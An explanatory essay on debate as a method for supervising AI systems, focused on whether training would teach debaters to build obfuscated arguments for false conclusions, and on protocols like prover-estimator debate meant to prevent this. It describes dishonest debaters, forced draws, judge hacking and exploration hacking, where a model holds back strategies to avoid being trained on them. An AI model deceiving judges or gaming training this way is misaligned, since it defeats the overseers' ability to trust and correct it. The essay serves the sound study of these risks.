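# Whether AI Systems Trained to Debate Would Learn Worst-Case Obfuscated Arguments

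## Debate training and the obfuscated arguments problem

Debate training is a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions that their supervisors can neither answer nor check by themselves. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge, a person or model that usually knows less than either of them, and training rewards the system that the judge picks as the winner. The method's inventors hoped that true answers would tend to win because an opponent could expose a lie. The obfuscated arguments problem is that a dishonest debater might make a long argument for a false conclusion in which nobody, including the opponent, can find the mistake. There are good reasons to think that such arguments exist, but it is much less clear that rewarding a model for winning debates would teach it to make them.

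### How debate training works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, laid out the game in five steps:

1. Both debaters see the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be identical.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner, under an instruction such as to favour whoever said the most useful true thing.
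5. One debater's win is the other's loss (the game is zero-sum), and each tries to make its own chance of winning as large as possible.

After the verdict, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the debaters' internal parameters to make moves that led to a win more likely and moves that led to a loss less likely. It does not adjust the judge. The cycle repeats with new questions many thousands of times. Usually one model plays both sides, which is called self-play, so the opponent improves at the same rate as the player. The debates can stop once training ends, because the developers want the answer at step two, from a model that has learned which answers survive an attack.

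The 2018 paper illustrates debate with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of dispute down to a point that the judge can settle, instead of listing every consideration for and against each place. A debater who changes the subject halfway, for example by proposing Hawaii, has conceded.

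*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent Google DeepMind training run that used a one-sided form of debate with current language models. A proposer writes a solution to a competition mathematics problem, and a critic then argues that the solution is wrong. One Gemini model plays both parts, and a weaker, frozen Gemini model votes eight times on whether the proposer's final answer is correct. If six of the eight votes go to the proposer, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only for measurement, because the tasks for which people want debate would have no answer key. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in a blog post with the same title as the paper that deployment keeps only the proposer's first response. They compare the critic to a lawyer with a duty to argue one side, and they mostly do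 not mind if it lies, as long as the proposer's answers are correct.

Debate was proposed to address a limit on human feedback. People can demonstrate some tasks for a model to imitate. They can also judge some tasks they cannot perform. Few people could steer a simulated robot through a backflip, for example, but anyone can see whether it landed one. Other answers have flaws too subtle for a person to notice. A second system could point these out, but an alleged flaw may not be real, so the first system needs a chance to reply, and the continuing exchange becomes a debate. Irving and colleagues compared this to the board game Go, where an amateur cannot evaluate a professional's move but can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score.

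They also proved that, with perfect play, debate before a judge limited to polynomial time (roughly, a practical amount of computing) can settle any question in PSPACE, the very large class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

One of the paper's examples shows where that assumption matters. Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number, and she must also say how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, then her count for at least one of the halves is false, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they repeat the process until a single number remains, which the judge can test for primality. A range of a billion numbers takes about thirty rounds. The procedure depends on Bob knowing,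 at every round, which half has the false count. He could count the primes himself if he had unlimited computing power, but a real Bob may be quite sure that the total is wrong without knowing which half contains the error.

### An argument whose flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano showed how a dishonest debater could exploit this ignorance. Their example is RSA-2048, a number 2,048 binary digits long that is the product of two large primes nobody has identified. The debaters argue over whether the number has any prime factors other than itself.

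The honest debater says that RSA-2048 has factors other than 1 and itself, and has a proof. Quick tests can tell whether a number is prime without finding its factors, and one such test reports that RSA-2048 is not prime. A certain lemma holds, and it implies that the test is never wrong when it reports that a number is not prime, so RSA-2048 must have such factors.

The dishonest debater says no, picks a number X, and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. If both claims were true, the conclusion would follow. The dishonest debater chooses X so that, as far as either debater can tell, a factor is about as likely to be below X as above it.

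The honest debater knows that at least one of the two claims is false, but she cannot say which. If she could reliably tell, for any X, whether a factor lies below it, she could keep halving the range and find the smaller factor after about a thousand answers. Picking out the false claim every time therefore amounts to factoring RSA-2048, which nobody can do with a feasible amount of computation. She can only say that her own argument is good, so something in his must be wrong.

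The dishonest debater can also say that he doesn't know which step of the honest debater's proof fails, but that one must because his own argument is good. The same thing happens if the judge asks both sides to break their claims into smaller ones. Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving restated the example in 2024, in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*. In their version, the dishonest debater cuts the range into many intervals and denies that any of them contains a factor. At most two of those denials are false, so with a million intervals, a judge who checks one at random has at most a two-in-a-million chance of finding the flaw. Every step that anybody checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in the dishonest one. To tell them apart, the judge would have to check a great many steps. A judge who could do that could have both sides write out their proofs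 in full and skip the debate.

An obfuscated argument is an argument for a false conclusion, made in many plausible steps, whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate. Barnes and Christiano add that it can fool a judge only if the honest debater cannot convince the judge that a flaw, if there were one, would have been found by now.

The RSA example fails on this point, as they admit, and they do not believe it would cause trouble in a real debate. A proof that a primality test works is fairly short, and finding a mistake in it would be far easier than finding a factor of RSA-2048. The dishonest debater's failure to name a mistake in the proof is therefore evidence against him, while the honest debater's failure to name a factor means very little. A judge could learn to distrust arguments that rest on the absence of something so hard to find. The example illustrates the problem but leaves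 open whether ordinary subjects contain similar arguments without such a clear sign that a judge should distrust them.

### The physics debates

The evidence for this comes from debates between people. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how a team at OpenAI began testing debate in the second half of 2019 with people in every role. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but a careful grasp of concepts. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the debaters must say what happens to the water level when the ice melts. Two people who understood the physics debated each question. One honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right side more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide.

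The judges were meant to be intelligent but ignorant of physics, as a future human supervising a superhuman physicist might be by comparison. Workers from online platforms were inattentive or poor at critical reasoning, so the researchers added a screening test. By the 2020 write-up, they accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

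Honesty did badly at first, for reasons that had little to do with obfuscation. The dishonest debater dodged questions, or changed the subject, or let "the iceberg" mean the ice alone in one sentence and the ice plus its air bubble in the next. The team patched the rules each time. Debaters had to zoom in on one disputed claim per round, and they could question an earlier "copy" of their opponent that did not know how the debate had gone since. (With people this took some pretending.)

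One problem that the patches did not fix appeared early, when Beth Barnes played both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. As the honest debater, she was confident that, friction aside, the water must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that the pressure would be higher in one pipe and that its water would squirt farther. She was pretty sure this argument was wrong but could not find the flaw in it. The team called this the long computation problem at the time, and worried that a dishonest debater could use it to force a draw.

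By late 2020, Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. They published three, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each is a tree with the main question at the top and subquestions beneath it. Every question has an honest and a dishonest answer, and the dishonest answers to the subquestions are supposed to imply the dishonest answer above them. Somewhere in the tree, either a node does not follow from its children or a dishonest answer is plainly worse than the honest one. But nothing at the early branchings shows which half of the tree contains the mistake, and Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find it other than checking every node.

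A judge can't safely reject arguments simply for being this sprawling, because honest arguments can sprawl too. One honest tree had around 30 nodes with less than half of it written out, and another had more than 20 with only one branch finished. In the first tree, the debaters' confidence in the final claims differed by very little, at most 96% against nearly 100%, so a judge would often have needed to be 99% sure of something to side with the honest debater. The researchers thought this was probably too much to ask.

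The honest debater also cannot always explain why the other argument seems wrong. An expert may rightly be 90% confident of an answer but unable to write down steps that would make a layperson equally confident, because the expert trusts certain concepts from having used them on many problems. The feeling that a problem has been set up in a messy way may be a good reason to doubt an argument, but it is hard to defend in a debate.

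These debates involved no trained models. In an April 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, Barnes said that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that a debater can produce obfuscated arguments. They had come up with a number of them, looked them over, and judged that with practice a person could get good at producing more. They had not systematically tried the arguments on other experts, who might have spotted the flaws. Barnes was still pessimistic about debate, but granted that others need not be persuaded. The debates seem best treated as a worrying demonstration by people who knew the game well, which doesn't show how often debate would fail. They could also understate the danger, since models might be better than people at constructing such arguments.

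### Existence, reward and discovery

If the physics arguments are as good as they looked, then an obfuscating strategy exists, and a debater who knew the strategy could use it. The judge and the rules determine whether the game would reward that debater. In the 2019 debates, an argument stood unless the opponent could show a flaw in it, so obfuscation would have won outright. A judge who rejected every long argument would remove that reward, but honest debaters often need long arguments too, and a dishonest opponent could then defeat those arguments by insisting that there must be a mistake somewhere. Barnes told Filan that the team worried about forced draws as much as dishonest wins, because a debate that always ends in a draw is useless.

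Training may not produce a strategy even if the strategy exists and would be rewarded, because reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that the model already happens to produce. The dishonest debaters in the physics experiments were assigned a wrong answer to defend, understood the rules well, and had time to look for weak spots. A model in training starts with its existing habits, and in the original game it may choose which answer to defend, including the true one. If it does begin to argue dishonestly, a partly developed obfuscation may lose to an alert opponent and earn no reward, while a cruder trick may be rewarded immediately. However, many small training steps can lead a model to behaviour that it would almost never have produced at the start.

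In 2018, Irving and colleagues distinguished the question of whether near-perfect play in debate is truthful from the related question of whether practical training methods can find such play. They hoped that self-play would settle close to an equilibrium, where neither debater can gain by changing only its own strategy, but they knew of no theory explaining why it should. They could imagine it cycling instead. Both debaters would learn honesty, then forget how to catch lies for lack of practice, and then one of them would go back to lying and win for a while.

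The existence of obfuscated arguments does not show what debate training will produce, and researchers have drawn different lessons from it. Some would plan for a worst-case debater, one that plays the most damaging strategy its computing power allows, whether or not training would find it. They want guarantees like those that *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* borrows from cryptography. Others expect training to produce mostly honest debaters, because they think lying well against a capable opponent is harder than refuting a lie. Still others expect debaters to fail in easier ways first, by exploiting a judge's weakness for long or emphatic arguments. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless the designers restrict them.

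## The case for planning against the worst case

There is reason to plan for a worst-case debater even if models don't want to deceive anyone. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earned reward, and a debate rewards arguments that the opponent fails to answer. Suppose a model accidentally makes a muddled argument for a wrong answer, and the mistake happens to be hard to find. If the opponent can't find it, the model avoids a loss it deserved, and the next update makes similar arguments slightly more likely. Over thousands of debates, the model could learn to make such arguments regularly.

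Irving and colleagues acknowledged this worry in 2018, writing that training a model to be as convincing as possible sounds similar to training it to deceive. They kept the game adversarial instead of rewarding both debaters when both are honest, because nobody has a definition of honesty to base that reward on, and two debaters who share a reward could settle on consistent lies. Debate therefore depends on the opponent's ability to point out the flaw in a deceptive argument.

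*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes obfuscation as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw. Two honest debaters of equal skill also come out even, so a debater who can always force a draw does as well by lying as by telling the truth, and the reward gives it no incentive to return to honesty.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) add that obfuscation emerged naturally in the OpenAI experiments, and they take this to suggest that training is likely to drift towards it in some settings. The experiments are limited evidence for this because the debaters were people. They showed that a determined human can find the strategy, but they did not show that gradient updates would.

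### Guarantees instead of observations

If a developer trains some debaters and they don't obfuscate, that is only weak evidence that more capable successors won't, because building a good obfuscated argument takes skill the first debaters may lack. People are also most likely to recognise an obfuscated argument when they already know the answer to the question, which is when they don't need debate. Worst-case planners therefore want a guarantee that covers every strategy a debater could feasibly carry out, including strategies nobody has thought of.

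In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving take cryptography as their model. The designers of an encryption scheme try to show that anyone who broke it with a feasible amount of computing could also solve a problem that experts believe to be infeasible, such as factoring very large numbers. This argument covers any such attacker, so the designers do not study how typical eavesdroppers behave. Brown-Cohen and Irving hope that debate protocols can play a similar part in training AI systems. One of their examples is Robert Moses, who never held elected office in New York but gained enormous power by drafting laws with a few well-placed phrases that legislators overlooked. A language model that drafts laws could do the same. Paying expert lawyers to check every line of every training example would cost far too much, so Brown-Cohen and Irving would have an equally competent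 opponent, an "anti-Moses", attack the drafts. A guarantee should hold against the most capable Moses that the available computing power allows, not just an average one.

A guarantee of this sort already existed for a restricted case. One debater writes out its entire reasoning in steps that a person could judge, the other points to a single step, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater can then win with little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even if the dishonest debater uses vastly more. But a model may have learned shortcuts from an enormous amount of training data, and spelling out the justification for those shortcuts could take too long to be practical. The obvious way to save effort is to expand only the disputed parts of the argument, but that makes obfuscation possible again.

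There is also a reason to plan for the worst case even if average results are good. A trained system that is right 999 times in 1,000 will make about 100 mistakes in 100,000 answers. If those mistakes are scattered at random over unimportant questions, they matter little. But a debater that obfuscates whenever it can do so undetected would make its mistakes where checking is hardest, and some of those questions may be very important. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every remaining error does as much harm as possible. They then restrict their argument to "low-stakes" uses, where a few bad actions cannot cause a catastrophe and developers can keep retraining the system while it is in use.

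*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* warns that people often conflate distinct reasons for assuming the worst, and the reasons for doing so here also differ. The argument from selection implies that ordinary training tends to produce obfuscation. The argument from stronger models implies only that nobody can rule out obfuscation by looking at today's models, and the argument from rare failures holds even if obfuscation is uncommon. Someone could therefore reject the claim about selection and still want a guarantee against obfuscation.

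Other researchers think guarantees this strong may be unnecessary, or too slow to arrive. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan, which assumes that AI capabilities will not make large, sudden jumps as computing power and research effort gradually increase. If so, developers can test their methods as models improve and prepare only for the next several increases in scale. The plan favours methods that fit easily into current training, because powerful systems might arrive by 2030 and it is unclear whether approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees would be ready by then. Brown-Cohen is one of the plan's core contributors, so the two camps overlap. On this view, obfuscation should first appear in a clumsy form that developers can catch. That seems reasonable as long as developers would recognise it, which is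 the main difficulty.

### Prover-estimator debate

The most developed product of worst-case planning is prover-estimator debate, the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose. Under the older rules for recursive debate, the opponent must say which step of an argument is wrong. In the RSA-2048 example nobody can do that. The new rules ask the opponent, called the estimator, only for probabilities, and leave it to the debater who made the argument, the prover, to show that those probabilities are wrong. A debate runs like this:

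1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover gets a small payment if its answer matches a random draw made with that probability.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. It then breaks the claim into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including to their combinations.
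4. A random draw from those probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and the rules work out what this would imply for the claim above. The prover gains if it called the direction of the estimator's error correctly and loses if it called it wrongly. The estimator's payoff is the exact opposite.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2. At the bottom, human judgement replaces the random draw.

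Suppose a dishonest prover supports a false claim with ten subclaims, one of which must be false, and neither side has any idea which. The estimator can say that the main claim is false and that each subclaim has a 10% chance of being false. The prover then has to pick a subclaim on which the estimator is badly wrong. Whichever it picks is probably true, and the estimator gave it a 90% chance of being true, so the estimate is off by only a tenth. If the prover obfuscates again one level down, the error shrinks to about a hundredth. The prover can't get any reward because it doesn't know where its own mistake is, whereas that ignorance protected it under the old rules.

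The paper's main theorem has one half about lying provers and another about honest ones. Let *d* be the number of levels through which a debate descends, and let ρ measure how fragile the prover's arguments are, in a sense explained below. For every strategy the prover might use, there is an estimator that holds the prover's average payoff to at most

*c*/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where *c* is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly and η is a margin that extra computation by the estimator can shrink. An honest prover with good enough arguments can secure at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on nearly all questions, whatever the estimator does. With ρ = 4 and three levels, honesty earns at least 1/256 on those questions. A prover that is wrong a fifth of the time earns at most 1/320 plus the margin. Lying therefore loses, but by very little, in a game where the last round alone can pay up to 1. Brown-Cohen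 and colleagues accept that the size of this gap matters for training. If an opponent in the old recursive game picks subclaims at random, with ten subclaims at each of three levels, it takes around 1,000 debates to catch a single flaw. Their protocol should need a number of debates that grows like ρᵈ, which here is 64.

The honest half of the theorem requires *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. Suppose the claim is that most published studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. Errors would have to flip a quarter of the favourable studies to overturn the claim, so the argument is stable with ρ = 4, no matter how many studies there are. A proof that needs all of its hundred steps to hold is much more fragile.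 If each step has a 1% chance of failing and no two steps ever fail together, the proof is certain to fail, so ρ is 100.

Without stability, a dishonest estimator could cheat an honest prover by being completely wrong about the main claim and spreading the error so thinly over the subclaims that each probability was nearly right. The prover would then find nothing worth challenging. The bound on a lying prover does not need stability, so the protocol errs on the side of rejecting arguments. If no stable argument is available, the prover's payoff is lower than it would be for honest success, and the developers can see from it that training has failed.

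Honest arguments can also be long and delicate, which troubled Barnes and Christiano. The new protocol doesn't solve this, because it rejects delicate arguments whether they are honest or not. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that the arguments people care about divide fairly cleanly into mathematical proofs, which a computer could check, and conclusions that rest on a lot of noisy evidence, which debate could handle. Nobody knows how much ordinary reasoning is of the second kind. An earlier preprint also defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. The three researchers who found the error joined the paper and fixed it.

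The protocol also depends on assumptions about computing power. An honest prover must be able to answer every subquestion it raises, and it can then compete with an estimator of any size. The estimator needs more computation than the prover, though Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the amounts comparable. That holds if the number of subclaims at each level, *q*, is small and fixed, because the bound on the estimator's size contains the factor 2³ᑫ, which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The bound is an upper limit, and a trained network might need far less.

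The proof also gives no practical way to build its estimator. The construction starts with an estimator that gives every combination of answers the same probability. Whenever a test based on the prover's own abilities can tell the estimates from the truth, the construction adjusts them slightly in the right direction. No such test remains after a limited number of adjustments, so the finished estimator is reasonably small. But each adjustment requires knowing the truth, which would take an exponential amount of computation. The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but training would have to find one.

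The theorem also does not rule out rare failures, because it concerns averages over a distribution of questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not claim that the judge can tell who is right in every debate. A prover could satisfy the theorem and still be wrong on a small number of extremely important questions, so Buhl and colleagues need the low-stakes assumption even with this protocol.

### From equilibrium to training

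A result about the best strategies in a game helps only if training gets close to them. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that no practical system would play debate perfectly. They hoped that debaters near the equilibrium would still try to be honest, even if they sometimes missed an argument, but they called this hope far from a solid argument. Much would depend on how highly the judge values a better argument compared with the exposure of a flaw.

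Brown-Cohen and colleagues do better here, because they prove a result about approximate equilibria. The prover will answer correctly more than 1 − 5ε of the time if neither side can gain as much as ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ by changing its strategy. In the example with ρ = 4 and three levels, guaranteeing 80% correct answers would require that neither side could gain as much as 1/6,400. It would be hard to confirm that a large neural network had come that close to equilibrium, since someone would have to search for better strategies that training missed.

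Training may also never settle. Irving and colleagues imagined a cycle in which honest debaters forget how to catch lies. One remedy is to keep a pool of opponents from earlier in training so that the debaters stay in practice. They thought this might help but could not promise that it would. The first version of AlphaGo, the program that learned to beat professional Go players, used such a pool, but later versions did not.

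They noticed a related problem with debaters that might manipulate the judge. A system may be safe because its debaters stay honest throughout training, or because debate would correct them if one suddenly turned dishonest. If it is safe only because they have stayed honest, a large enough disturbance could make it unsafe. Obfuscation fits this pattern rather well, since a critic that has faced only straightforward arguments has had no practice against obfuscated ones.

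Prover-estimator debate requires an equilibrium in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then finds its best reply. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always learns against an estimator that has adapted to its current strategy. They report no training experiments. In the simpler proposer-and-critic game, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep training stable, and still had to limit the length of the critic's replies to stop the critic from winning almost every debate.

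Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that earlier theory analysed debate as a game and largely ignored its use as a training method. They study debaters who do not know in advance how the judge decides and must learn from one verdict at a time. In one example, the debate is about a single yes-or-no question, and the proposer can choose between two arguments. One argument leads to the correct verdict whatever the opponent replies. With the other, the verdict depends on the reply, and some opponents will reply in a way that lets the proposer win. Such an opponent still counts as optimal by the usual worst-case standard, because a perfect proposer would beat any opponent in every round. A proposer that starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument, which happens a quarter of the time, keeps winning against such an opponent and never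 has a reason to change.

The remedy is to hold the opponent responsible only for losses it could have avoided. Under that standard, the expected number of wrong answers in this example falls to at most 1.5, however long training lasts. But Lechner and colleagues also construct a problem on which adversarial debaters who meet the better standard can still be wrong half the time, while two debaters who cooperated to learn the judge's rule would make at most one mistake. These examples show that two players can each be optimal, in a sense theorists commonly use, and keep giving wrong answers forever. They are little evidence of how often real training fails. The opponent in the first example throws away rounds it could have won, which gradient descent would normally discourage.

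Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, sketch a safety case based on debate, meaning a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company's sealed-off data centre. The argument requires training to have reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better with any other policy. Developers could see improvement level off, but a model can also stop improving because it is stuck in a mediocre strategy. By their own account, there is only weak evidence that training could find the right equilibrium in reasonable time. Efficient methods exist for leader-follower games small enough to write out as a table of moves and payoffs, but debate is not such a game. They also worry that turning a model's intuitive knowledge into step-by-step arguments might require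 enormous trees of claims.

The sketch must also assume that the debaters explore adequately. A model might engage in exploration hacking, which means avoiding certain strategies because training would reinforce them if they succeeded. For example, it might hold back a good counterargument that it does not want people to learn about. One possible check is to freeze the prover and train the estimator further against it. If the prover's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that the pair had not left good strategies untried. Buhl and colleagues list several such ideas but do not know how to get robust guarantees, which they call a major gap.

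As they point out, though, more exploration need not lead to better outcomes if the reward is faulty. If obfuscation wins under a protocol, a training run that searches thoroughly is more likely to discover it, and poor exploration might be all that keeps the debaters honest. This seems to me the best reason to want a protocol that can withstand a worst-case debater.

 A developer who relies on thorough training to reach honesty needs the most rewarding strategy to be an honest one.

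### What the proofs are for

None of this predicts what a trained model will do. The theorem about prover-estimator debate shows that a suitable estimator could limit a liar's payoff, but a real estimator may be nothing like it. The comparison with cryptography is weakest here, because the honest parties in an encrypted exchange follow a procedure that someone has specified, and only the attacker's behaviour is unknown. In debate training, the defender must learn its part from the same imperfect process that produces the attacker, so a proof that a good defence exists is less useful than it would be if someone could simply implement that defence.

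Brown-Cohen and Irving had already conceded much of this. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* they write that a protocol with good theoretical properties does not guarantee that a model trained with it will behave exactly as intended. They want mathematical grounds for choosing one training setup over another, and clear limits on how things can go wrong. This is a fair reply, because if a protocol rewards obfuscation, better training makes matters worse, and it is useful to know that before training begins. But the reply also limits what worst-case planning can contribute to a forecast. Such planning can identify a strategy that training would reward if the model found it, but the chance of the model finding it depends on how hard such arguments are to build, where the model starts, and what else earns reward during training.

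## The case for expecting mostly honest debaters

Optimists accept that obfuscated arguments exist but think training would not reward them much. A debater who obfuscates takes a risk that an honest debater does not, because the opponent might find the flaw. If that risk is usually large enough to matter, reinforcement learning should push models towards honesty even though nobody can define honesty for them.

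### Lying and refuting

Irving and colleagues based their proposal on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend every part of a false story because the opponent can refute it by exposing a single flaw. They treated this as an empirical claim that might hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, they hoped that both debaters at any equilibrium would try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.

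The first evidence came from a game about handwritten digits. Researchers trained a small image classifier to guess a digit from six randomly chosen pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time. Two players who could see the whole image then competed with this classifier as the judge. One named the true digit and the other named a false one, and they took turns revealing three pixels each. The honest player won 88.9% of the games. Much of the improvement came from making the liar name a digit in advance. When the liar didn't have to, and any wrong guess by the classifier counted as a win for the liar, the honest player won only 74.4% of the games.

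They also had people informally debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, with each debater allowed to reveal a single pixel. Lying was extremely difficult once the players knew how to play. For example, the honest debater, Alice, points to the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit that it is an eye, so he says it is a blade of grass, and Alice asks why there is no green just above or below it.

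Nobody could misreport a pixel in either game, and anyone who saw the photograph knew which of Bob's claims was false. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument doesn't know which claim is false. The games therefore support the central claim for lies that an opponent can locate, but they provide little evidence about other lies. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), debates between stronger models should produce better verdicts as long as the models get better at refuting as they get better at arguing. Self-play should improve both skills at a similar pace.

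Irving and colleagues suggested showing each debater the other's internal activations, which would make a deliberate lie easy to notice, though not necessarily to refute. This would help less against obfuscation. The opponent might see that the obfuscator doesn't believe its own conclusion, but couldn't learn from the activations where the flaw is, because the obfuscator doesn't know either.

### Free choice of sides

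In a courtroom or a school debating contest, somebody usually has to argue for the weaker side. In the original debate game, a debater who knows the truth can always choose to defend it, so nobody has the job of fooling the judge. If both debaters give the true answer, they compete over who explains it better or notices something the other missed.

An invented example shows how this affects the incentive to obfuscate. Two equally skilled debaters each choose between arguing honestly for the true answer and obfuscating for a false one. The opponent finds the flaw in an obfuscated argument with probability L. If an honest opponent finds it, the obfuscator loses. In all other cases, the judge can't tell who is right and in effect flips a coin. The table gives a debater's chance of winning.

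| | Opponent is honest | Opponent obfuscates |
|---|---|---|
| Debater is honest | 0.5 | 0.5(1 + L) |
| Debater obfuscates | 0.5(1 − L) | 0.5 |

An honest debater's win rate is L/2 higher than an obfuscator's, whatever the opponent does. If opponents find three flaws in ten, an obfuscator wins 35% of its debates against honest opponents, compared with the 50% it would have won by being honest. The two strategies do equally well only when L is zero, meaning opponents never find the flaw.

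The tie still matters because Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a protocol as successful only if every equilibrium leads to correct answers on almost all questions. When L is zero, two debaters who both obfuscate are also at an equilibrium, so the example fails their test. A very small L is not much better. If L is 0.02, honesty wins 50% of the time and obfuscation 49%, and clearly distinguishing that gap from chance takes roughly ten thousand debates. A long training run might be enough to detect it, but almost anything else that affects the verdict could outweigh it.

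### Where the incentive fails

The coin flip assumes a judge with no preference between the two answers. Suppose instead that the judge picks the obfuscator with probability *b* when nobody has found the flaw. The obfuscator then wins *b*(1 − L) of the time against an honest opponent, which is more than half if *b* is greater than 0.5/(1 − L). That threshold is 62.5% when L is 0.2 and about 51% when L is 0.02.

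Human judges could easily be that biased. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. They suggested using a majority vote among several judges, or giving more weight to people who judge well. A judge may also be too weak to follow a correct refutation, which has the same effect as a low L. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues to the judge unopposed. Debate did better only if the judge was above a certain level of ability. One of the pairs above that level was Claude Opus 4.6 arguing before Opus 4.5.

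Even an unbiased judge and debaters who state only facts can produce a wrong verdict. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models debaters who choose their answers freely and then take turns revealing facts. The judge knows how likely each possible state of the world is and updates correctly on each fact, but hears only a limited number of them. If each debater has enough turns to reveal every fact that the answer depends on, the true answer wins, because an honest debater can present all of those facts alone. If the answer depends on even one more fact than each debater can reveal, the winning answer can be as wrong as possible.

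If the answer is yes only when twenty conditions hold, and each debater has nineteen turns, the honest debater can't establish all twenty without the opponent's help, which the opponent can withhold by talking about something else. In another of Kovařík and Carey's examples, the dishonest debater brings up an unlikely problem, and the honest one has to spend a turn on the equally unlikely fact that resolves it. Enough such problems will use up the honest debater's turns. Kovařík and Carey suggest checking how much the result changes when the debaters swap speaking order. If speaking last is a large advantage, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth.

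The payoff example also assumes that debaters know the truth. A debater who sincerely defends a mistaken answer has the same chance of winning as a liar whose flaw is equally hard to find, and if both debaters make the same mistake, neither will correct it. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* mentions the related difficulty of choosing between two wrong answers in a way that moves the model in the right direction.

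Irving and colleagues would let a debater answer that a question is too hard, as long as it can defend that answer. For example, a debater that says a Go game will last too long to settle would have to play on and delay defeat long enough to prove it. But debate would be useless if claiming ignorance always won, and a good obfuscator could presumably make an answerable question look too hard to answer.

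Some formats also assign debaters a side. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained has to attack even a correct solution. Conceding honestly would earn it almost no reward, so obfuscation is the better strategy unless the proposer almost always finds the flaw. The proposer still has a reason to be right. With L at 0.3, a correct answer survives 65% of obfuscated attacks, while an obfuscated wrong answer survives only 35% of honest ones. But the critic practices making bad arguments against correct answers, and because the same model plays both roles, it might learn to defend its own wrong answers the same way.

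Choosing the true answer at the start doesn't guarantee honest arguments later. A debater who is losing has a reason to make the outcome more random, for example by muddling the argument, much as a Go player who is behind may start a large fight. Irving and colleagues suggested that judges could give scores on a scale instead of a simple win or loss, so that a move that makes the outcome more random but is worse on average would be penalized.

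Finally, training may not produce the behavior that good incentives favor. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports that, in prover-estimator games, the incentives at equilibrium did not reliably lead gradient-based training to that equilibrium. The agents exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into strategies that conveyed no useful information. This counts against a confident prediction of honesty, but it does not show that the agents learned to build arguments with hidden flaws.

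### Compact and stable honest arguments

Much of the disagreement is about how large L would be in practice. A recent theoretical result shows how a protocol could guarantee a minimum chance of catching a lie. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, describe a game in which the critic does not need to know where the flaw is:

1. Alice answers the question, breaks her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true.
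2. Bob calculates how easily errors in the subclaims could overturn her conclusion. If her argument is too sensitive, she loses immediately.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities that reflect how much each one matters, and the process repeats on that subclaim. Human judgement settles the last one.

Suppose Alice's claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and she says that 66 do. If her claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't really support it, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of picking one of them. If she says that only 50 papers support it, a single false one could overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Bob doesn't have to do that under the rules, because Alice loses for relying on such a fragile argument.

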